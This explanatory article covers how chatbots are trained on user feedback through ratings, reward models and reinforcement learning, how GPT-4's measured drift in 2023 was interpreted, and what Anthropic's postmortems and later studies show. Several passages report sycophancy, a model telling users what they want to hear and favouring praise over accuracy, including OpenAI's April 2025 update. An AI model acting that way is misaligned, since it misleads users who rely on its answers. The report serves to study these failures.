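# Learning from user feedback and the reliability of deployed chatbots

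## How does a chatbot learn from its users?

Learning from user feedback means improving a chatbot by training it on what its users say and do. Some feedback is deliberate, such as a thumbs-down or a message pointing out a mistake. The company infers other feedback from behaviour. For example, a user who rephrases a question was probably unhappy with the first answer. The large AI companies now reserve the right to train on such feedback, and a few have described how they do it.

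People often claim that user feedback corrects a chatbot's mistakes, since millions of users will run into errors that no developer thought to test for. They also claim that feedback can make a chatbot less reliable if nobody monitors it, since users do not always reward the right answer. Reliability means how consistently a chatbot gives correct and appropriate answers to the same kind of request. A single update could have both effects, for example by fixing a chatbot's arithmetic while making its advice worse.

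Liu (2024), in *ChatGPT*, a review of the chatbot's effects on its users, assumes that user feedback corrects the chatbot's errors. Liu writes that ChatGPT "can self-optimize" by continuously learning from user feedback, and that the training filters out incorrect text because human evaluators mark it. This account suggests that users report errors, staff verify them and the company retrains the model. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a similar process, in which reviewers assess whether the chatbot's answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for the models to learn from. But the reviewers see only a subset of chats. Liu's evaluators, moreover, judge answers as part of the training process and are not ChatGPT's ordinary users. Much of the dispute is about whether users judge answers as well as these evaluators do.

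### What changes, and what stays fixed

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, which are billions of numbers. These numbers normally stay fixed while people talk to the chatbot. If a user tells it that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, it can use the correction for the rest of the conversation, because everything said so far is part of its input. But the correction does not change the weights, so the next user gets the same model. The weights change only when the developer trains and releases a new version.

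Memory is separate from training, though the two can look alike from the outside. Microsoft says that its chatbot, Copilot, remembers details such as a user's name, interests and goals if personalisation is on, and users can keep it on even if they refuse to let Microsoft train on their chats. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes a similar distinction among research systems, separating methods that store what they learn in a memory outside the model from those that update its weights. The agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) in *Learning on the Job* (2026) use memory, storing feedback after each task and drawing on it later while their weights stay frozen. A bad weight update reaches everyone who uses the model, whereas a bad memory usually hurts one user or one company.

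The developer can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. This changes the chatbot for everyone within minutes without changing its weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used a new system prompt in April 2025 to reduce the effects of a faulty update, then restored the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

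Drift is a change over time in how the same named service answers the same requests, for better or worse. Outsiders can measure drift by sending the same questions every month, but they may not be able to tell whether a new system prompt or new weights caused it. Drift also doesn't show that a model has lost any ability. Capability is what a model can do when someone asks in the best way, and behaviour is what it does by default. Suppose a chatbot stops pointing out the errors in people's tax returns. It may still find them when someone asks it to mark the return as an inspector would, but its behaviour has got worse, and that ability doesn't help a user who trusts its default answer. This fault is called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

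### From a thumbs-down to a new version

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, gets a confident wrong answer and presses thumbs-down. The fullest account of how such feedback is used comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters are meant to entertain, and Meta's goal was engagement, so the case differs from medical advice, but the steps are similar to those OpenAI describes, in less detail, for ChatGPT.

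A click rating an answer is useless on its own, so OpenAI also collects the conversation. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on the entire conversation around a rated answer.

Meta's characters produce millions of interactions, far too many to train on, so Nie and colleagues then filter them. They first screen the interactions for privacy and safety. Next they thin out near-duplicates, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Finally they adjust the mix so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of the samples are opening turns, because first impressions matter. Most rated conversations are presumably dropped during this filtering.

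The examples that remain after filtering go to annotators, people hired to compare or rate answers under written guidelines. At Meta, annotators see the conversation and the latest answer or answers. They respond to set questions about quality, pick the more engaging of two candidate answers, or rewrite a poor one. In a system built for medical questions, someone could check at this stage whether the user with the two medicines was right to complain.

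Developers then use the annotators' choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT's style of conversation possible. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard process. Annotators rank a model's outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. Developers use these predictions in place of human judgments because no staff could judge every answer that a chatbot writes during training.

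Meta's reward models, like most, use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the chatbot's instructions and the conversation so far, *y_c* is the answer the annotator chose, and *y_r* is the answer the annotator rejected. The reward *r_θ(x, y)* is the single number that the reward model, with weights *θ*, gives to answer *y* in that context. The left-hand side is the probability, given *x*, that a person prefers *y_c* to *y_r*, where ≻ means "is preferred to". The function *σ* maps any number *z* to a value between 0 and 1, and *e* is about 2.718.

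If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% if the difference is 2. Training adjusts *θ* to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss, −log *σ*(*r_θ*(*x*, *y_c*) − *r_θ*(*x*, *y_r*)). The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the rejected one. If it scores the chosen answer 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the weights much more.

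The reward is the number that best predicts which answer people pick, and nothing in the formula refers to truth. It tracks whatever quality people favor, whether that is correctness, length or kindness. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that a main aim of the procedure is to need less explicit human input, which also leaves people fewer chances to notice that an answer is false.

A thumbs-down does not fit the formula well because the user saw only one answer and had nothing to compare it with. Nie and colleagues handled such signals with separate models, most of which estimate the probability that a user will react to an answer in a certain way. They tried five reactions: carrying on the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. They kept two, carrying on and the thumbs-up, and used them only to help select training examples.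 The thumbs-down might therefore never have affected the weights directly in Meta's system. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the chatbot to raise.

With the scores in hand, the developer trains the chatbot itself. One method is rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to a real user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and if the best one clears a threshold it becomes an example for the chatbot to imitate. Reinforcement learning goes further. The chatbot writes answers, the reward signals rate them, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In a common form the training maximises

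$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where 𝔼 is the average over prompts *x* and the answers *y* that the chatbot writes to them, and *π* is the chatbot, viewed as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The reference version *π_ref* is usually an earlier state of the same model. The term *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the number *β* sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. A small *β* lets the chatbot go a long way in search of a higher score.

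In practice, a chatbot is trained on more than one reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, and says that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting behaviour. A thumbs-down can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much weight user ratings are given, which users don't see.

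Before releasing a candidate model, the developer evaluates it. OpenAI runs it through fixed sets of test questions, has experts spend time talking to it, checks it for safety, and then tries it on a small share of users in an A/B test, which gives random groups different versions and compares the results. Meta's A/B tests ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on each version. If the results look good, the developer releases the new model to everyone. The user with the two medicines may or may not get a better answer from it, and the next round of feedback is about the new model.

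Companies update their models at very different rates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the Composer model's weights, runs tests and can ship a new version every five hours. Even there, a single user's comment doesn't change the model they are using, because the feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches of interactions to make progress.

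### Ratings, behaviour and corrections

Annotator feedback and user feedback have nearly opposite strengths. Annotators have guidelines, time, and often two answers to compare, but they are judging answers to someone else's problem. Users may soon find out whether the code ran or the recipe worked, but they usually see only one answer and can rate it for any reason. Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences their main reward because they could closely control the quality and make-up of that data, while the user data stayed noisy after extensive filtering.

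Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately judge a response with a thumbs up or down, an emoji or a written comment. They also give behavioural signals through ordinary use. Cursor's team, for example, looks at whether a suggested edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Behavioural signals are far more numerous because users don't have to do anything extra to provide them, but they are harder to interpret. A user may continue a conversation because the last answer was good, or because it was wrong and still needs fixing.

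Corrections in plain words carry the most information because they can name the mistake, but they can also mix different kinds of feedback. A user who asks for an email might reply, "No, the meeting is on Thursday, keep it shorter, and my boss is impossible." *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes splitting such a message into parts before training on any of it. The task required the change to the meeting day. The length is a preference that holds for some users or some emails, and the remark about the boss should change nothing. Methods that reduce the whole message to one score lose these differences.

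*Learning on the Job* distinguishes two kinds of feedback, a distinction that matters for the claim that feedback corrects a chatbot. The weaker kind only confirms an outcome, as when a customer agrees that a problem is solved. The stronger kind provides the right answer from an outside source, such as an expert's review. In the experiments, an automatic evaluator supplies both without error, so the results help show whether such feedback is enough to learn from, but not how often real users provide it.

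### Who trains on users' conversations

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six US developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The companies' own pages mostly support this finding. OpenAI may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out. The same applies to xAI's chatbot Grok (xAI, 2025). Google trains on Gemini chats while its Keep Activity setting is on, which is the default for adults with personal accounts, as the anoni.net community reported in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis. Since its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic has asked consumer users to choose whether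 it may train on their chats, and it trains on the chats of those who allow it.

Microsoft trains on consumers' Copilot chats unless they opt out, but excludes people who are not signed in, under-18s and users in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI all keep business customers' data out of training, either by default or altogether. As a result, the feedback comes disproportionately from consumers, and less from people using a chatbot at a bank or a hospital, who may be better placed to spot a wrong answer.

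Companies often apply looser rules to ratings than to chats. At OpenAI, Google and xAI, feedback may be used for training even if the user has opted out. OpenAI may use the entire conversation, and Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the comment. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the whole conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for up to five years and may use it for training. Microsoft wrote in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that its models can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections in aggregate.

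These permissions are weak evidence of what companies do. A company that is allowed to train on ratings might use them heavily, use them only to find topics on which its model does badly, or ignore them. The accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor are stronger evidence because they describe what the engineers did with the signals.

### Four links in the worry

User feedback can make a chatbot less reliable through training only if four conditions all hold for the same update.

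1. User feedback enters training. It has to influence the weights, either as a reward or by deciding which examples the model learns from. Ratings that sit in a database do nothing.
2. The feedback carries systematic error. Random misclicks largely cancel out over millions of ratings. The trouble comes from errors that lean the same way, such as a general fondness for answers that agree with the user.
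3. Training amplifies the error. A slight lean in the ratings could stay slight in the finished model, and few people would notice. The worry needs the search for higher scores to turn it into something larger.
4. No independent check stops the release. Monitoring means checks on the feedback, the updated model or its effects that do not rely on the feedback signal being optimised. An A/B test that counts thumbs is therefore poor monitoring for a model trained to earn thumbs, since a fault that users like will show up in the results as an improvement.

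## Did ChatGPT become less reliable in 2023, and was feedback the cause?

The belief that ChatGPT gets worse over time spread in mid-2023. OpenAI had released GPT‑4, then its strongest model, in March, and by June some paying users thought it had declined. The news site Futurism quoted one who wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that it was "like driving a Ferrari for a month" before it turned into an old pickup. Business Insider reported that others called the model "lazier" and "dumber". On 13 July Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, replied that each new version was smarter than the one before. He guessed that people who use a chatbot heavily start to notice faults they had missed at first.

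The following week, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published figures that appeared to show a decline. Some of the changes were real, but the most dramatic figure came largely from the choice of test questions. The researchers did not test whether user feedback contributed to the changes.

### Two snapshots, three months apart

OpenAI keeps dated copies of its models, called snapshots, which programmers can pay to use directly through an interface called the API. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT‑4 and GPT‑3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. They gave both snapshots the same prompts, kept the default system prompt and set the randomness of the answers close to zero.

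The first version of the paper covered four tasks. In the one that made the news, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT‑4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June. Futurism wrote that the study affirmed what users had been saying for more than a month. But GPT‑3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8% on the same questions.

A revised version, from October 2023, doubled the number of tasks and changed the prime test.

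| Task | GPT‑4, March to June | GPT‑3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly (100) | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% to 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
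| Code that runs as delivered (50 problems) | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | up 2 points | up 2 points |

This table doesn't clearly show a general decline. GPT‑3.5 improved at both kinds of arithmetic while GPT‑4 got worse at them, and on the Wikipedia questions the model that did better in March did worse in June. For two of the tasks, it isn't clear which direction is worse. The models were not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so GPT‑4's fall from 21% to 5% is arguably an improvement. GPT‑4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. When Chen and colleagues combined it with the same questions, GPT‑4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June.

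### The trouble with testing only primes

Within days, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined the first version in their essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that the last digit alone would not show that a number was composite. The March version of GPT‑4 called nearly all of these numbers prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT‑3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were mostly guessing and that the updates had changed which answer they guessed.

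A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model pays no attention to the number and answers "not prime" with probability *q*. It will be right on a share 1 − *q* of the primes and a share *q* of the composites. On a test with equal numbers of each, its expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever *q* is. A model that says "not prime" 97.6% of the time therefore scores 2.4% on a test made up of primes, 97.6% on a test made up of composites and 50% on a balanced one. If an update turned a model that nearly always says "prime" into one that nearly always says "not prime", its score on the first test would collapse, though it had never been able to tell the two apart.

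For the revised test, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT‑4's June answers fit the guessing account almost exactly. Composites correctly labelled composite made up 49.9% of all the answers, and primes wrongly labelled composite made up 48.8%. GPT‑4 therefore answered "composite" 98.7% of the time (the paper gives the sum as 99.7%, apparently a slip) and correctly identified only 2.4% of the primes.

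The March score of 84% is well above chance. If GPT‑4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, yet it failed on nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites. This is probably because most composites are easy to identify. About two thirds of those between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of about 84%.

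The match could be a coincidence, but it fits some of the March answers that Chen and colleagues print. The model correctly rejected 16,450 as even and 9,175 as a multiple of 5, then called 4,323 prime after wrongly stating that it is not divisible by 3. For 19,997, it listed the primes to try and declared that none was a factor, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as pretending to do the calculation, but Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers, judged the logic mostly sound and found the right conclusion in seven.

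### Skipping the working

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT‑4 had stopped working through problems. Their prompts told the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), so that it would write out intermediate results before answering. GPT‑4's answers to the prime number questions averaged 638 characters in March and 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]".

To measure how much the instruction to show working helped, the researchers also asked the questions without it. The March version scored 59.6% without the instruction and 84.0% with it. The June version scored 51.0% without it and 51.1% with it, so the instruction made practically no difference to that version.

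The happy-number task is better evidence that something had gone wrong, because a model can't do well on it by favouring yes or no. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval. In March, GPT‑4 scored 83.6% with the step-by-step instruction and 27.0% without it, so working through the steps helped it then. In June it scored 35.2% with the instruction and 32.0% without it. It mostly answered 0 or 1, which will often be right by luck when the interval holds ten numbers or fewer.

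Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the study gives no evidence that GPT‑4 lost an ability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, the later training, is much cheaper and happens regularly, and it can bring out or suppress what the model can already do. Their essay came out before the happy-number results, but the argument also applies to those results. A model that skips the working will fail even if it could have done it, and Chen and colleagues did not look for a different prompt that would have made the June version do the working.

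This is a fair defence of the model's capability, but not of its reliability. A prompt that worked in March usually got a wrong answer in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is "little comfort" to frustrated users that the abilities they need still exist if they have to find new prompts to reach them.

### Capital letters and quotation marks

Several of the other large changes were due to formatting. The code test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and the researchers passed each answer straight to the site's automatic judge. The share it accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to add three quotation marks on either side of its code, along with the word "python", and the judge could not run the result.

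Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the paper never checked whether the code was correct. In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the tests again. GPT‑4 now solved 26 of the 50 problems (52%) in March and 35 (70%) in June, while GPT‑3.5 rose from 46% to 48%. GPT‑4's answers therefore show either a steep fall or a clear rise, depending on whether the program that receives them can handle the extra text.

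Formatting also helps explain GPT‑4's biggest gain. For the Wikipedia questions, the researchers used LangChain, a popular toolkit for building software with language models, which requires each reply to be in a fixed format. In one example from March, GPT‑4 found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and LangChain returned an error. If many of the failures were like that one, the jump from 1.2% to 37.8% is poor evidence of how well GPT‑4 could answer such questions.

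Chen and colleagues propose that these changes all occurred because GPT‑4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this ability with simple commands. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT‑4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. When they told it not to apologise or mention being an AI, compliance fell from 74% to 19%. It could still add commas or remove quotation marks about as well as before, but when given both commands at once, its success rate fell by 24 percentage points.

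Some of these results have the same weakness as the code test. In the square-bracket task, the June version used the brackets but failed because it capitalised the first letter of the answer. That small fault led to a fall of 99 points. GPT‑4 does seem to have become worse at following instructions more broadly, since it also ignored the instruction to think step by step, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI's updates had that effect.

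### What survives of the study

The study does show that a service with the same name can behave very differently after three months, and that the change can break software that depends on it. A company whose software directly ran code written by GPT‑4 could have found most of that code failing in June, even though the code itself was better than in March.

A small change in an average score can hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT‑4's score fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The update could have broken as many as 8% of the answers while fixing 4%. GPT‑3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion poll. Some of that change was random, but when the researchers asked the same snapshot the questions twice, only 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

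Users could not anticipate these changes. OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months, after which developers had to move to a newer one. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT‑4 was getting worse and thought the novelty had worn off. But Willison (2023) also suggested that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here", since nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation.

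### How feedback got the blame

The early complaints were about suspected cost-cutting, not feedback. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the popular theory was that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT‑4 worse to save computing costs. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

Feedback was one possible explanation for the study's results, and Zaharia speculated publicly that RLHF might be part of the problem. In the paper's introduction, Chen and colleagues describe in general terms how updates might work, and they list user feedback, other data and design changes as possible inputs. They say in the same paragraph that when and how OpenAI updates its models is opaque. In the conclusion, they note that training a model to do better at some tasks can have side effects on others, but they don't claim to know what OpenAI had trained its models on.

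To test whether feedback was the cause, someone would have to train two copies of the March model, identical except that only one learned from user feedback, and compare them in June. Only OpenAI could have done that. Chen and colleagues compared the released March and June versions, which may have differed in many ways.

The changes themselves are weak evidence against feedback as the cause. People were using both models in ChatGPT, so if learning from users generally damaged a model, we would expect both to get worse, but GPT‑3.5 got better at arithmetic. GPT‑4 began declining poll questions on the grounds that it had no personal opinions, which seems more like company policy than something users had asked for. It's also hard to see why anyone would reward a model for ignoring a request to show its working.

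The code markers are a better candidate for a change caused by feedback. Chen and colleagues think they were probably there to make code display neatly in a chat window. People who read code in ChatGPT would presumably like that and might rate it highly, but the markers would break programs that received the same text through the API. If those ratings led the model to add the markers, feedback from one group of users made it worse for another. But OpenAI's engineers could just as easily have added them on purpose.

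### Other ways for a chatbot to get worse

Fine-tuning doesn't have to involve user feedback, since developers also use annotators' work and safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, as a simplification, that one snapshot may have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and another on more questions about composites, which alone could have reversed the guesses.

Rising expectations, Welinder's explanation, could account for complaints about a model that hasn't changed, but not for the differences that Chen and colleagues measured, since both snapshots got identical prompts. The complaints and the measurements may also be about different things. The Decoder, a news site, reported in July 2023 that users often noticed a gap between GPT‑4 in the API and GPT‑4 in ChatGPT, where OpenAI regularly adjusted how the model was integrated. A comparison of API snapshots can neither confirm nor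 rule out a decline that happened only in ChatGPT.

OpenAI never published a full explanation of what users noticed in 2023. More recently, developers have begun to publish detailed postmortems of failures, which show how easily a chatbot can get worse while its weights stay the same.

In August 2025 people began to report poor answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three bugs in the systems that run the model:

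- **Routing.** Some requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, went to servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. After a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, it reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had bad answers again and again while others noticed nothing.
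- **Corrupted output.** A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- **Dropped words.** The model picks each next piece of text from the likeliest candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them, and a fault in the underlying software sometimes made it lose the best candidate. An older workaround had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the problem.

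Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User reports helped the engineers find the bugs, which they then fixed. In this case, user feedback helped correct a chatbot's mistakes without any training.

A second case is closer to the complaints of 2023. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, said for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces this to three changes in the product. On 4 March, the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March, it added a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt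 that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Engineers removed that line after they tested the prompt line by line and found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The first of these changes began with user feedback. Users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made it think less. Users then complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Feedback therefore contributed to both the decline and the repair, each time through a decision by staff.

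None of the three changes affected the API, so an outside test like the one Chen and colleagues ran would have found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), who had been sceptical in 2023, accepted that these complaints came from real problems, although the problems were not in the models themselves.

These cases show that widespread complaints, or even a measured drop, are weak evidence about the cause until someone has examined the system itself. Feedback may still be to blame in other cases, and OpenAI named the new reward based on users' ratings as a likely contributor to the sycophancy of its April 2025 update.

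### Three years on

Results from 2023 describe models that OpenAI replaced long ago. Research on chatbots generally lags behind the products. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models, and the models they tested had a median age of 474 days when the work appeared online. Researchers need to put the same questions to successive models to find out whether chatbots have become less reliable over the longer term.

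Avancini and Longui (2026), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature*, asked ChatGPT 36 questions about children's growth problems, each in three wordings, and asked them again after three months and after a year. The first two rounds used GPT‑4 and the third used GPT‑4o. Three specialists scored the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing which round they came from.

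Between the first two rounds, 20.4% of the scores fell and 8.3% rose, a difference that Avancini and Longui don't consider significant. Between the first round and the third, 33.3% rose and 18.5% fell. They call this improvement significant in their conclusion, but the statistical test doesn't support that. When they sorted the answers into low and high scores, 19.4% had moved from low to high and 10.2% from high to low. The p-value was 0.110, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

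The models differed much more in how often they advised the user to see a health professional than in accuracy. GPT‑4 did so in 80.6% of its answers in the first round and 85.2% in the second, but GPT‑4o did so in 34.3%. A child with a treatable growth disorder can permanently lose height if treatment is delayed, so a parent might be worse off with the newer model even if its explanations were slightly better.

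Avancini and Longui suggest that RLHF may have trained the model to satisfy users with complete answers, or that OpenAI may have made the change deliberately. Both are possible, but as in 2023, the researchers compared two products from the outside and could only guess that feedback was the cause. GPT‑4o was also a new model rather than an update of GPT‑4, so even more had changed between the rounds than between the March and June 2023 snapshots.

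The broadest comparison so far is *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026). James Zou, who also co-wrote the 2023 study, and his Stanford colleague Owen Queen repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, most of them unflattering. They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to see how much of the original effect remained. They count a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the effect was left by September 2026.

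By that measure, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired ones were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking a fact in the middle of a long document. In 2023, other researchers had found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT, then running on GPT‑3.5, were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT‑6.1‑Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented references.

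Chatbots now make far fewer of the kinds of error that people complained about most in 2023, but other weaknesses have grown. Models now favour their own work more when they judge writing, choose less randomly when asked for a random number, and match their praise more closely to the user's preferences.

That last finding is about sycophancy, and it seems to conflict with one of the expired findings. Newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, yet they are more inclined to praise what the user already likes. Training on users' approval could produce this combination if people have learned to value a chatbot that sticks to the facts when challenged but still enjoy hearing that their work is good. However, the 20 models also differ in size, training data and almost everything else, so the comparison can't show that feedback made the flattery worse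 or got rid of the fake references.

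## When does learning from users make a chatbot better?

Researchers can isolate the effect of feedback by training a model on its users' reactions and comparing the result with the model they started from. Comparing released products can't isolate it, because too much else changes between them. Several teams have trained and compared models this way since 2019, and most found that the chatbot improved. But the improvement means little unless they measured it with something other than the feedback.

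### What users know

Developers can test a chatbot only on requests that somebody thought to write down. They can pay people to write more, but Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that paid workers follow the researchers' instructions, so their conversations are unlikely to match what the public wants. Meta therefore put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public website in August 2022.

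BlenderBot 3 had a safety filter for offensive messages, trained on existing datasets. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four standard tests, using a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. On conversations from the website, it scored only 51, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. That comparison is a little unfair because the filter had been running on the site, so the unsafe replies left in the data were the ones it had missed. After the team retrained it on labelled conversations from the site, it scored 98 there. It did about as well as before on three of the older tests and worse on the fourth.

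Users also know what they were trying to do. Someone who asks for a table of last year's sales knows whether "last year" meant the calendar year or the financial year, while an annotator has to guess. Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's coding model Composer mainly in simulated programming environments, write that these can copy a computer closely but that the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate.

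Reactions can also be easier to understand than the task itself. A listener who hears "no, not that one" knows that the last choice was wrong without knowing which one was right. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. They expect a model to recognise approval and frustration even in a task at which it usually fails.

### Do corrections contain anything new?

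All this assumes that users give a model information it couldn't have produced alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested that assumption in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They started with strong answers to 500 hard questions from real users and used a model to insert errors, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. A second model then revised each flawed answer, once with feedback about the error and once without.

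Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. In a repeat of the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, Gemini solved the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen solved it 53% and 26% of the time. Feedback helped the stronger model less, so corrections may become less valuable as models improve, but Gemini's gain of 19 percentage points on real complaints is still large.

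The result for the planted errors is more reliable because the judge, another model, could check each revision against a known mistake. In the real conversations, it could only check whether the revision did what the user had asked, which favours the version written with access to the complaint. Human checkers agreed well with the judge on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but weakly on the real complaints (0.24). The experiment shows that complaints contain useful information, but it does not show that a model can learn that information through training, because the models only revised single answers and their weights did not change.

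In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite answers based on users' complaints, then trained on the rewrites. This improved performance on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that such results partly reflect poor judging. They took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, allowing ties. In the real conversations, it chose the successful revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A judge without information about what the user wanted can easily choose a well-written answer that doesn't solve the problem.

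Figures from Liu and colleagues partly support this explanation. Their scoring model rated an answer written with the feedback above one written from scratch only 19% of the time when the feedback was left out of the model's input, and 48% of the time when it was included. But 48% is still less than half, so poor judging may be only part of the explanation.

### The self-feeding chatbot and BlenderBot

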